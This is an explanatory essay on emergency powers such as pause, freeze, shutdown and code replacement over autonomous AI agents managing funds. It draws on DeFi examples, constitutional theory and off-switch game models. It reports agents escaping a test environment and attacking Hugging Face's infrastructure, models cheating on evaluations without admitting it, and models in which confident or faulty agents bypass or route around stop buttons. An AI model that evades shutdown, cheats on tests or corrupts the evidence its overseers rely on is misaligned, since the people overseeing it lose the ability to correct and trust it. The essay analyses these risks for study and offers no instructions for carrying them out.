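# Emergency powers over autonomous AI agents, and whether they can stay limited

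## What emergency powers over an AI agent are

An emergency power over an AI agent is a right to interrupt the agent, or a system that it runs, outside the normal rules to prevent serious harm. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or funds with little human direction at each step. Its operator is the person or body that deploys it and has technical or legal control over it. Operators often keep the emergency powers, but a council, a market authority or a government can hold them too. If an operator tells the public that its agent is independent, keeping a right to switch it off seems to contradict that claim, but giving up the right seems reckless while nobody knows how the agent behaves under strain.

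Suppose a small company deploys an agent that manages a treasury of 20 million dollars and runs a lending market. Some users deposit digital assets to earn interest, and others borrow against collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may liquidate the loan by paying off the debt and taking the collateral. The agent sets the interest rates, chooses which assets count as collateral and invests the treasury. No employee approves these decisions, and the company advertises the agent as independent. In its terms of service, the company also reserves the right to pause the market, freeze withdrawals and replace the agent's code "in an emergency".

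Rights like these are common, though the company in the example is invented. When the blockchain firm Consensys (2020) audited Aave, a large lending market, it listed a single administrator role that could freeze the pool of any one asset, pause the whole market and update the code behind the market's tokens.

### How a program can hold money

Markets of this sort run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Their rules are written in smart contracts, programs on the ledger that can hold their own balance. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* uses Nick Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine, where the right money and the right button always produce the snack. The contract runs as written, nobody can delete it by default, and nobody can reverse a transaction with it.

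A program that runs as written can still give different people different rights. In the page's sample program, a cupcake machine, anyone can buy a cupcake, but one line of code lets only the owner refill the machine. A right to pause has to be written into the code in the same way.

Replacing code requires a workaround, because a program already on the ledger cannot change. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another Ethereum page, describes it. Users call a fixed front contract, which passes each call to a separate contract containing the rules. Anyone authorized to point the front contract to a different rules contract can change the rules without changing the address users see.

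Whoever holds an account's private key, a long secret number that produces signatures, controls the account. The network checks only the signature, so a thief with the key has the same control as the owner. Multi-signature control spreads this risk across several keys by requiring, for example, valid signatures from any four of seven. The account then remains usable if three keys are lost, and no key holder can act alone.

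### Pause, freeze, shutdown and reassignment

People use these words loosely. The useful way to separate them is by what each power leaves alone.

A pause temporarily halts a market, a function or a whole system without changing its ownership or code. According to Aave's *Frozen Markets and Reserves*, users of a paused pool cannot deposit, withdraw, borrow, repay or liquidate. A borrower whose collateral is losing value therefore cannot repay during the pause, and may face liquidation as soon as the market reopens. To address this, Aave lets whoever lifts a pause set a grace period, specified in seconds, during which nobody can liquidate.

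A freeze blocks the movement of particular funds without changing who owns them. FATF (2019), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, tells governments that a freeze prohibits any transfer or conversion for as long as the official action behind it stays valid, and that the assets remain the holder's property. OFAC, the sanctions office of the US Treasury, likewise describes frozen property as "not seized", though the owner needs permission to do anything with it. If the invented company freezes one depositor's withdrawals, that depositor still owns the deposit and other depositors are unaffected. If it freezes every depositor, the result is hard to tell from a pause. Aave uses the word differently, since its "frozen" pools refuse new deposits and loans but allow withdrawals, which the invented company's freeze would block.

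A shutdown stops only the agent. The funds and the market's rules stay in place, which can be a problem because the smart contracts keep running. Loans and liquidations would continue at whatever interest rates the agent last set. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats this as a general difficulty with AI agents, since stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. He also points to chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. An operator of the treasury agent would probably want to pause new borrowing before switching off the agent.

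Reassignment moves frozen funds to someone else or rewrites the system. Its closest legal analogue is confiscation, which FATF defines as permanent deprivation. An operator can lift a pause or a freeze and return everyone to their earlier position, apart from any harm caused by the delay. Undoing a reassignment takes another reassignment. Blockchain communities have sometimes treated this difference as a real boundary. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes the response to a theft on the Sui network in May 2025. The validators (the parties that process transactions) froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. Recovering the money took a separate vote, in which 90.9 percent of the voting stake was in favor.

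The right to replace code belongs under reassignment, and whoever holds it can also do everything the other three powers allow. A company that can replace the treasury agent's code can install an agent that sends the treasury wherever the company likes. The same holds for the market's contracts. OpenZeppelin (2020), another auditor, found that the owner of Aave's early contracts could modify the protocol's whole logic, a privilege that the Aave team planned to hand to a governance system. Even careful limits on a pause do little if the party that can pause can also rewrite the program that contains those limits.

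### What "independent" can mean

The company's advertisement may be true in one sense of "independent" and false in another. The word can mean that an agent acts without step-by-step approval; that it holds its own keys and funds, so nobody else can sign for its account; or that no single party can override it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about approval. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Here "operator" means a user who directs the work, unlike the use of the word above.) The same AI model could work in the lending market at any of these levels.

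- At level 1 the company's staff set the interest rates, and the agent offers figures and suggestions.
- At level 2 staff and agent divide the work, and staff can take over any task.
- At level 3 the agent plans and runs the market and consults the staff, who can pause it at a step and ask for changes but may have no means of taking the controls.
- At level 4 the staff hear from the agent only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs their approval.
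- At level 5 they read the logs, and their only control is an emergency off-switch.

The model is equally capable throughout, which reflects the essay's main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised for months and still be unable to do much.

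Level 5 includes an off-switch, so an agent can be independent, in the sense of acting without approval, even if its operator has a right to shut it down. The same is true if the operator has a right to pause, freeze or even reassign, provided that it seldom uses it. Being able to rewrite the code is not the same as approving the agent's actions, but an operator who pauses the market every week until it likes the agent's plans is in effect requiring approval. The levels also show why the design of the emergency power matters more as autonomy rises, because staff at level 2 can correct one bad step, while staff at level 5 have only a single blunt control.

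An agent keeps its keys and funds through a pause. It also keeps them through a shutdown, unless the only copy of the keys disappears with the running program. Under a freeze, the agent still owns the funds but cannot use them. This can happen even if the keys are sealed in a part of the processor that the operator cannot read. Elem and Talmon note that the issuers of the dollar-backed coins USDT and USDC can block any address, so if the treasury holds such coins, a company with no connection to the agent can freeze them. A power of reassignment lets somebody else move the money, so the agent lacks independent control of its funds even if the power is never used.

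In the strictest sense, the claim is that no one party can override the agent, so it depends on who holds the power. The claim fails if the operator alone holds any of the four powers. It can still hold if four of seven unrelated key holders must sign, or if a community must vote. The key holders must be separate parties, so seven employees of one company count as one. Elem and Talmon describe a public dispute over this point. The crypto exchange Bybit listed the VeChain network among those with hidden freezing capabilities. VeChain didn't dispute that the network could freeze accounts, but answered that its validators enforce a blocklist that its community authorised by vote in 2019.

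| Power | What it leaves unchanged | Acts without step-by-step approval | Holds its own keys and funds | No one party can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Ownership, code | Compatible if rare | Compatible | Only if independent parties must agree |
| Freeze | Ownership, other people's dealings | Compatible if rare | Keeps title, loses use | Only if independent parties must agree |
| Shutdown | Funds, market rules | Compatible; level 5 includes it | Compatible if the keys survive | Only if independent parties must agree |
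| Reassignment | Nothing for certain | Compatible if rare | Incompatible | Only if independent parties must agree |

By this standard, the invented company can truthfully say that its agent acts without approval. It cannot say that the agent controls its own treasury, because the company could gain control of the keys by replacing the code, nor can it say that nobody can override the agent. American lawmakers have separated similar questions for decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts). The Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation* describes a bill that makes one protection for developers depend on whether they control customers' funds. Another part of the bill directs the securities regulator to look at who controls the protocol.

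### A power that grows, or one that goes too soon

An emergency power can expand into routine use. The company first pauses its market during a theft, and few users object. It pauses again for a software upgrade, and later in a bad week when a large depositor wants to leave. Over time, the pauses spread from one asset to the whole market and last months instead of hours. By then the company uses the power in ordinary business, and the agent runs the market only when the company has no strong opinion about what it should do.

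It can be hard to tell whether emergency powers have grown just by counting them. In December 2023, Aave (2023) carried out a proposal that let its emergency administrator freeze individual pools in the older version of the market. The administrator could already pause that version, so the change added a power. But the proposal called freezing "less invasive" than a pause, and an administrator who can freeze pools may use the pause less often.

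The opposite risk is that the power disappears before the agent deserves trust. Under pressure to make its advertisement true, the company might destroy its keys before the agent has been through a market crash. Something similar has happened with ordinary smart contracts. The designers of Balancer, a trading protocol, let the team pause some of its pools only for a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually become unalterable. Elem and Talmon report that when an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, nobody could pause the pools whose period had run out. The team paused newer pools that were still within their period and contained the loss there.

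It is harder to say when the time has come for an AI agent. The essay on autonomy levels proposes a test in which the agent works through a set of tasks with a user on standby, and evaluators record how much help it needs. An agent that succeeds alone rates level 5. But the test measures how much help an agent needs, and one that needs none could still be a poor choice to leave alone with 20 million dollars.

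An expiry date prevents an emergency power from becoming permanent, but it also means nobody can step in after that date. Whether the power can stay small without ending too early depends on how its holders and designers define it. Five features matter most: scope, holder, trigger, duration, and review with conditions for restart.

### Five features of a limited power

Scope is how much an intervention affects. Elem and Talmon rank it from broadest to narrowest: a whole network, one asset, one application, one function, or a single account. Operators can build in quite fine distinctions. Maple Finance's *Emergency Pause* lets named officers of the lending platform halt everything, one contract, or everything except a chosen function, so that a halt does not block the repair. Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* recommends that managers of its lending vaults restrict and leave a market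 by default when the concern is about that market alone.

The holder may be a set of key holders, an emergency council with a written and limited mandate, or a whole community that votes. Smaller groups generally act faster. Wide distribution also has a less obvious weakness, that nobody may act, which Perez illustrates with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone present may press it, the danger is easy to see, and stopping is generally safe. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

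A trigger is the event or evidence that permits the holder to act. Perez asks separately what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts, but in the lending market the two questions are connected. A sudden outflow of deposits could be a theft or a wave of lawful withdrawals. The company may have the best data to tell which, but it also has its own reasons to keep the deposits.

Duration covers both how long one intervention lasts and how long the power itself exists. A single pause may be limited to three days, for example, and the power to pause may have a sunset, which is a rule that ends the power on a date or when a condition is met. Either limit can exist without the other. A company may hold a permanent right to pause an agent for three days at a time, and if nothing prevents it from renewing the pause, it can extend the pause indefinitely.

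Review rules specify who examines an intervention afterwards, and restart conditions specify what must be true before the system runs again. Perez finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting it. Without restart conditions, a temporary halt can continue only because nobody is responsible for ending it.

The invented company's terms do badly on all five. "In an emergency" barely defines a trigger, the scope is the whole market, one company holds every power, and there is no time limit or review. A tighter clause might let four of seven named key holders, no more than two of them from the company, stop new borrowing against one asset for 72 hours after its price data fails. They would have to publish their reasons within a day, and borrowing would resume once an outside auditor had confirmed the repair. Even that clause would not restrain anyone if the company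 kept its right to replace the code.

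## How political and legal theory justifies and limits last-resort powers

### The Roman model

In a crisis, somebody must be able to act faster than the normal rules allow, but that person may then keep the power. Constitutions have to solve this problem, which the company's terms of service leave open. The Roman Republic dealt with it through a temporary office, the dictatorship. If a war or revolt seemed too much for the ordinary magistrates, the Senate called on the consuls, the two annually elected heads of government, to name a dictator. He could command the army and override legal protections that bound the consuls. But he had to leave office within six months and could not change the constitution.

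In *The Law of the Exception*, the political scientists Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) use this office as the pattern for a "conservative" model of emergency power, meaning that the holder may suspend the normal order only to restore it. In this model, someone other than the holder declares the emergency, and the holder serves a fixed term.

These conditions depend on one another. A dictator who could declare the emergency himself would have a reason to declare one, and without a fixed term he could stay in power by deciding that the danger had not passed. If he could permanently change the constitution, the six-month limit would hardly matter, because he could use that time to extend his term. Rome eventually lost these limits. Sulla took the dictatorship without a time limit in 82 BC and used it to rewrite the constitution, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

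For the lending market, the Roman model would mean that an outside body declares the emergency, key holders pause the market for a fixed time, and nobody uses the pause to change the agent or the rules. But the model assumes that the old order was sound and that the threat came from elsewhere. If the threat is a flaw in the market's own contracts, restoring the old order would bring back the flaw, so somebody has to change the code before the market can reopen. The best way to respect the model is probably to bar the people who can pause the market from approving the repair, and to put the repair through the same vote or audit as any other change.

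Ferejohn and Pasquino contrast the conservative model with a legislative one, which democracies now use more often. In the legislative model, parliament gives the executive special powers through an ordinary statute rather than an emergency clause. Parliament and the courts keep working, which is an advantage over a dictatorship, but the statute looks like any other law and may stay in force after the crisis. An operator does something similar when it responds to each incident by adding an administrator role through a routine upgrade.

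*The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues that political control can sometimes restrain emergency powers better than law can, and sometimes sooner. The depositors have this kind of control because they can take their money elsewhere if the company pauses the market for bad reasons. But they lose that control as soon as the company freezes withdrawals. This is a reason to put tighter legal limits on a withdrawal freeze than on a pause of new loans, even if both last three days.

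### Emergencies that nobody ends

A fixed term does little to limit emergency powers if the holder's allies can easily renew it. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the next two 70 percent, and every extension after that 80 percent.

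Ackerman raises the required majority in steps because a government usually commands a simple majority already and can easily get its consent. Each step lets a smaller minority end the emergency. At 60 percent, opponents need just over two fifths of the votes, and at 80 percent, just over one fifth. Critics can fairly object that a minority might use this power to extract unrelated concessions during a real war. Ackerman accepts that risk because he thinks permanent emergencies are the more likely failure.

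Israel has one of the longest-running states of emergency. According to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency*, the Provisional State Council declared it at the country's founding in 1948, and it has been in effect ever since. The declaration lets the government issue regulations that override legislation, subject to legal limits. It also keeps in force certain laws and orders that depend on an emergency existing, which helps explain why it has lasted. If parliament let the emergency lapse, it would have to replace all of those laws at once, which gets harder as more of them accumulate.

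The Knesset, Israel's parliament, usually renews the declaration a year at a time. ECO's article on the November 2025 renewal, *Israel aprova prolongamento do estado de emergência* (2025), dated the emergency from the Hamas attacks of October 2023, but it had begun 75 years earlier. The mistake is easy to make because each new crisis gives a new reason for a power that already existed.

After the election of 27 October 2026, the Knesset voted 8 to 1 to extend the declaration again, until 18 March 2027. That is 89 percent of the votes cast, which would meet even Ackerman's highest threshold of 80 percent. If the threshold applied to all 120 members, however, the extension would need 96 votes. To restrain renewals, a rule that requires rising majorities must therefore also specify whether they are majorities of votes cast or of all members.

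Individual measures have followed the same course as the declaration. In April 2024 the Knesset gave the prime minister and the communications minister power to close foreign media that they considered a serious risk to security, and the government used it to shut down Al Jazeera's operations in Israel. By November 2025, ECO reported, members were debating a bill to make the law permanent. The Knesset also extended wartime detention rules to 31 January 2027 through two bills, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года*. One, which passed by nine votes to none, keeps suspects in war-related cases from meeting lawyers. Its explanatory note acknowledged the ceasefire but cited new arrests and continuing investigations as reasons for the extension.

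Israel's record shows how little effort renewing emergency powers can take once people are used to it. The record does not prove that each renewal was wrong, because Israel faces repeated attacks.

The seven key holders of the lending market could copy Ackerman's scheme by requiring four signatures for the first 72 hours, five for the next 72 and six after that. Under Ackerman's scheme, a failed vote returns the country to its ordinary law, but in the market it might reopen a contract that a thief can still empty. It would be safer for an expired pause to lift only in part, letting users repay loans and withdraw deposits but blocking new borrowing until the contract is repaired.

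### Does an override rule out independence?

Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional theorist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, took the harshest view of emergency powers. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can suspend the law altogether and then use force to restore normal conditions. If he is right, limits on emergency power are mostly ineffective.

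The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains his reasoning. General rules do not apply themselves, so somebody has to decide what they mean in a particular case. A critic can reply that the law itself may name that person, as it does when it gives a court jurisdiction. Schmitt answers that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot govern chaos. Nobody can list in advance future emergencies or the means they will require, so the law can at most specify who decides, not what to decide. He adds that the law need not even name anyone, since what matters is who can in fact suspend the rules.

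The argument carries over easily to AI agents. An operator with an override decides which situations are exceptional and can suspend the agent's normal rules in them. So the operator is sovereign over the agent, and the agent is never independent, even if it runs for ten years without interruption.

But this argument would also imply that nobody with a bank account is independent, since a court can freeze the account, and few people would accept that. The inference holds only if the override is unlimited and its holder alone judges when to use it. Only some overrides are like that, and Schmitt himself drew a similar distinction between two kinds of dictator. A *commissarial* dictator acts under a commission from someone else, for a limited time, to defend an existing constitution. A *sovereign* dictator sets the existing constitution aside and creates a new one, claiming to act for the people.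 The Roman dictator held a commission, and by Schmitt's definition he was not sovereign.

In a 1926 text on dictatorship that Endnotes has published, Schmitt also describes how the state of emergency became an established legal institution in the nineteenth century. It gave the state severe but specific powers, including military commanders' right to issue decrees, heavier punishments for certain crimes and special courts. Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, questions the division of political life into norms and exceptions. She criticizes the view that emergency powers cannot violate rights because those rights are not in effect during a real crisis. If she is right, a company that pauses its market still owes its depositors what it owed them the day before, and must justify each thing it withholds.

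The four powers over the treasury agent fall on different sides of Schmitt's line between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship. A pause or a freeze can be commissarial, because both leave the existing order in place. Replacing the agent's code during an emergency is closer to sovereign dictatorship, because it replaces that order with one the company wrote.

Schmitt would probably answer that a commission is only words, and that a holder with enough power can ignore it. That objection is good against a clause in the terms of service but much weaker against a smart contract. If the contract accepts a pause of at most 72 hours and nobody has a right to replace it, the key holders cannot use it to pause for a week, however grave they think the emergency is. This limit is a matter of fact, which is the kind of thing Schmitt said counted. However, the agent runs on servers, and whoever controls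 them can usually turn it off whatever the contract allows. A limit written into the contract therefore answers Schmitt better for the market than for the agent.

Against the invented company, the inference succeeds. The company's override has no effective limit, and the company alone judges when to use it.

The authority that grants a commission must also be fit to do so. Nguyen (2026), the head of the Boston Global Forum, argues in his essay *Who May Command?* that an AI agent should act only within a bounded mandate that an identifiable human authority can revoke, and that the people whom that authority governs should be able to revoke its power in turn. He admits that these demands conflict, because making every agent stoppable takes constant monitoring, complete logs and the power to halt a system anywhere, all of which a tyrant would also want. He therefore proposes that no single laboratory,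 company or ministry should hold all of these capabilities. Part of his answer is an institution of his own initiative, to which the same requirements can be applied.

### Why an operator may stop an agent

Operators usually justify having the power to stop an agent by citing some mixture of harm to third parties, legal responsibility and the difficulty of knowing the agent's values. These grounds support different powers, and an operator can easily use one to justify a power that only another supports.

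Harm to outsiders is the least controversial ground for interfering with an agent. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of the risk. It stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An agent's independence, however valuable, does not give it a right to harm others in this way. This ground justifies only as much interference as is needed to prevent the harm. Operators are not the only ones who can rely on it, since Hugging Face had the same justification for blocking the agents from its own systems.

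Lawyers express that restriction through *proportionality*. Courts in many countries ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve the aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the damage. Similarly, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, allows a state to suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

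Suppose the price feed for one kind of collateral fails, so people can borrow against worthless assets. Stopping new loans against that asset would end the loss. Freezing every withdrawal might end it too, but it would fail the third question because the milder measure would be enough. "Last resort" is sensibly understood in the same way. The company needs good reason to think weaker measures would not be enough, but it need not try each one first while the money leaves.

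Legal responsibility provides a different argument for last-resort powers. Perez observes that the law has long assumed that people, not machines, resist regulation. Managers and engineers at Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and the law could punish them. If courts hold an operator responsible for what its agent does, it seems unfair to deny the operator the means to prevent it. The EU's AI Act goes further and in some cases requires the deployer of a high-risk system to suspend its use.

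The company's liability justifies a power to prevent acts for which it would be liable, but not broader powers. A company worried about its own losses will also want to stop other acts, including lawful investments that are doing badly. The justification is weaker still if an insurer could cover the damage, or if the law could let victims claim against funds that the agent owns.

An agent's values are hard to check, which is a reason to hold a power over it in reserve. Someone who inspects the treasury agent's record can see that it has behaved well so far, but not whether it would do so with ten times the money or with nobody watching. Tests provide only limited evidence, since a model may behave differently in them. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably acknowledged it.

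Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to keep an off-switch even while everything is going well. It does not justify using the switch on a particular day if the uncertainty was just as great the day before. The uncertainty should also shrink as methods of checking improve. An operator who cites it as a reason to keep the switch should be able to say what evidence would be enough to give the switch up, since otherwise the reserve power lasts forever by default.

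### Oversight now, autonomy later

Anthropic has adopted a version of this last argument. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct it trains them toward. Anthropic asks Claude to put "broad safety" ahead of its other values, including its wider ethical views, when they conflict. Broad safety mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems during the current stage of their development.

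Claude may disagree, argue through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. But Anthropic rules out resisting by illegitimate means, such as lying, sabotage, copying itself out of the company's control or fighting a shutdown. This rule holds even in extreme cases. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that Anthropic is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist retraining or shutdown.

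Anthropic's reason for a rule against ever resisting is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it. Even if Claude were right and had good grounds for confidence, the people overseeing it would not have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. The company concedes that the rule also forbids resistance where it would be right. It accepts this for now and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

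The arrangement shares the Roman model's conservative aim but not its fixed term. Anthropic holds the power to correct its AI models and also judges whether trust has grown enough to loosen that power. This is the main objection, and it stands even though the constitution openly acknowledges the arrangement's drawbacks. In Anthropic's defense, an end date chosen today would be arbitrary, since nobody knows when researchers will be able to verify a model's values. But even without a date, Anthropic need not rely on its own judgment. It could, for example, publish the tests that would justify each increase in autonomy and let an outside body decide whether a model had passed them.

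Another objection, from Nguyen, is that a machine may serve a bad ruler perfectly. Claude's freedom to refuse partly answers this, because a tyrant gets little use from a system that will not help. But it doesn't protect against a holder of emergency powers who retrains the system until it stops refusing, and under its constitution, Claude should not resist that retraining either.

### The case for giving AI systems property

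Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein share the same worry about untrustworthy AI but propose a quite different response. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) argues that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. The argument is based on what humans and AI systems each have reason to do, and does not depend on AI systems being conscious.

If a capable AI system has different goals from ours and expects people to switch it off, it does better by acting against them first. People who expect that do better by switching it off early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had left each other alone, but neither can count on the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein think trade can change this. If the system can sell its work and keep what it earns, each side has something to lose from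 a conflict, and every future exchange adds to that loss.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the treasury agent legally owns its 20 million dollars and the company earns 3 million a year by doing business with it. The company could seize the treasury once or keep trading. If it discounts future income at 10 percent a year and expects to trade indefinitely, that income is worth 30 million today, more than the treasury. If it expects only five more years of trade, the income is worth about 11.4 million, and seizure is more profitable. Trade alone protects the agent only while both sides expect it to continue for a long time. A legal right matters because a court can make seizure expensive even in the last year of trade.

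Under this proposal, the company would need legal grounds to freeze the agent's funds, as it would with a human owner, and unease would not be enough. This need not be slow, since English courts can freeze a person's assets before trial and without warning if the claimant shows a good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear. The claimant must normally promise to pay compensation if the order turns out to be wrong. A similar rule for agents would keep the freeze available and make the party that asked for it pay for mistakes.

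Even a fast court takes hours, though, and an agent can empty an account in seconds, so any workable version would have to allow a short freeze first and a hearing afterwards. A more fundamental problem is that the bargain keeps the peace only while each side needs the other. A more capable party can gain from trading with a less capable one without needing to, and an agent that has accumulated enough property may have less to fear from a fight. Granting property to a system with bad values also gives it the means to act on them.

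An operator can accept much of this proposal and still keep a power to pause the agent. But the proposal directly conflicts with a power to reassign the treasury. An operator that justifies its powers by its inability to verify the agent's values will want to be able to take the treasury back, and if it can do so at will, the agent does not own the treasury in any useful sense.

### Four questions for the treasury agent

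To make such disputes more concrete, Perez asks what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Suppose the treasury agent moves $6 million of its $20 million at three in the morning to an account nobody at the company recognizes. The agent may have found a good investment, or someone may have hijacked it.

An agent's engineering partly determines which of its activities can be interrupted. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorizations, from soft stops, which cut its permissions or its access to tools. He also includes controls built into the hardware. The company could remove the agent's permission to invest but let it keep setting interest rates, so the lending market would run normally. This is possible only if somebody gave the agent separate permissions for the two jobs beforehand, because otherwise the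 company has to stop both or neither.

The question of who may use an emergency power includes who may object to its use. For economic harms, among the AI incidents Perez studied, clear authority to intervene was missing more often than the technical means. The company's night engineer can probably cut the agent's permissions, but the terms of service do not specify whether she is allowed to. A sensible rule would let her suspend new investments for a few hours on her own and require the key holders' approval for anything longer. It would also give the agent's depositors a way to complain.

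How much evidence she needs should depend on what she proposes to do. Let *p* be the probability that the transfer is a theft, *L* the further loss if she does nothing, and *C* the cost of stopping an honest agent. If a stop would prevent the whole loss, she should act when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*). Suppose *L* is 6 million dollars. Suspending investments for a few hours might cost an honest agent 300,000 dollars, so a 5 percent chance of theft is enough. Freezing every depositor might cost 2 million, which raises the threshold to 25 percent. If taking the treasury away permanently would do 14 million dollars of damage, she would need to be 70 percent sure. These figures are invented, but for any given loss the threshold rises with *C*, so a single trigger for all of these powers would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

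Whose knowledge counts may be the hardest of the four questions. In Perez's account, it was the central issue in the dispute when the US government had two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026. The engineer knows the company's systems, an auditor knows the contracts, and the agent has the fullest record of its own decisions. Perez warns that an agent may corrupt the evidence people need to decide whether to stop it. The public ledger would show that 6 million dollars had left and which account it went to, but not why. To find out, the engineer and the auditor would have to read the agent's own records, which a hijacked agent could have written to make the transfer look like an ordinary investment.

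## When an agent has reason to accept being stopped

Suppose the night engineer decides to stop the agent from making new investments while she looks into the transfer. She may have good grounds and still fail, because an agent that can send money and run code may be able to get around her. Anthropic's reasons for asking Claude to accept correction are moral. Decision theorists and computer scientists have asked the narrower question of when an agent would let itself be stopped because that serves its own goals. Their models treat an agent as if it had beliefs and preferences and always chose what it expected to be best. Present AI agents fit that description only roughly, but the models show what operators assume when they count on an agent to cooperate.

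### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, or defer to her by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows how good the action would be.

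In the lending market, the action might be an investment that the agent estimates is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Investing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An engineer who never makes mistakes would allow the investment when it is good and block it when it is bad. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, more than either alternative, so the agent does best by leaving its off-switch alone.

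Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any such action. If the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because her decision carries information the agent lacks. If she blocks the investment, it must have been a bad one, which the agent also wanted to avoid. A switch that went off at random would give the agent no information. The value of deferring to it would be some average of the values of acting and switching off, which cannot be higher than the better of the two.

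Real engineers make mistakes, so let *e* be the probability that she decides wrongly, whether the investment is good or bad. Deferring is now worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 0.43. She only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the agent itself has so little idea whether the investment is good.

If the agent is more confident, with a probability of 0.9 that the investment is good, acting alone is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the agent defers only if *e* is below about 0.18. The same calculation gives the other rows.

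| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Agent defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0 |

The engineer is equally reliable in every row. Only the agent's confidence changes, and as it rises, the agent's reason to defer shrinks to nothing, whether or not that confidence is justified. An agent that is wrongly 99 percent sure would bypass an engineer who is right 97 times out of 100, even though she is there to catch confident mistakes.

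A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs less often when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive in those cases. They reach a similar conclusion, though, and it is sometimes clearly right for the machine to ignore the human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the point to any choice about whether to defer, which depends on how far the agent trusts its own judgment compared with the human's.

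An agent designed to doubt everything is not much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the agent has more actions to choose from. The agent does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. But a treasury agent that learns from years of the engineer's decisions should become more confident, and its reason to defer will fade. The game also assumes that the agent can learn about the action only from the engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

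### An agent with the wrong aims

The robot in the off-switch game has one great virtue, which is that it wants what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at what happens if a programmer gets this part wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a machine works out a person's aims from her behavior.)

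In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human cares about. In one case out of ten, the machine's code contains a sign error that makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human tells it. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 percent of the time, which produces an expected loss of 2.5, more than the best possible outcome is worth.

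Giving the human a stop button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. The machine is uncertain about the human's values, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but every possibility it considers is wrong. Instructions can't correct this error, because the machine doesn't account for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to stop on command, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe option and stop the machine if it heads for the risky one, which raises the game's average value to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route, and the average becomes negative again.

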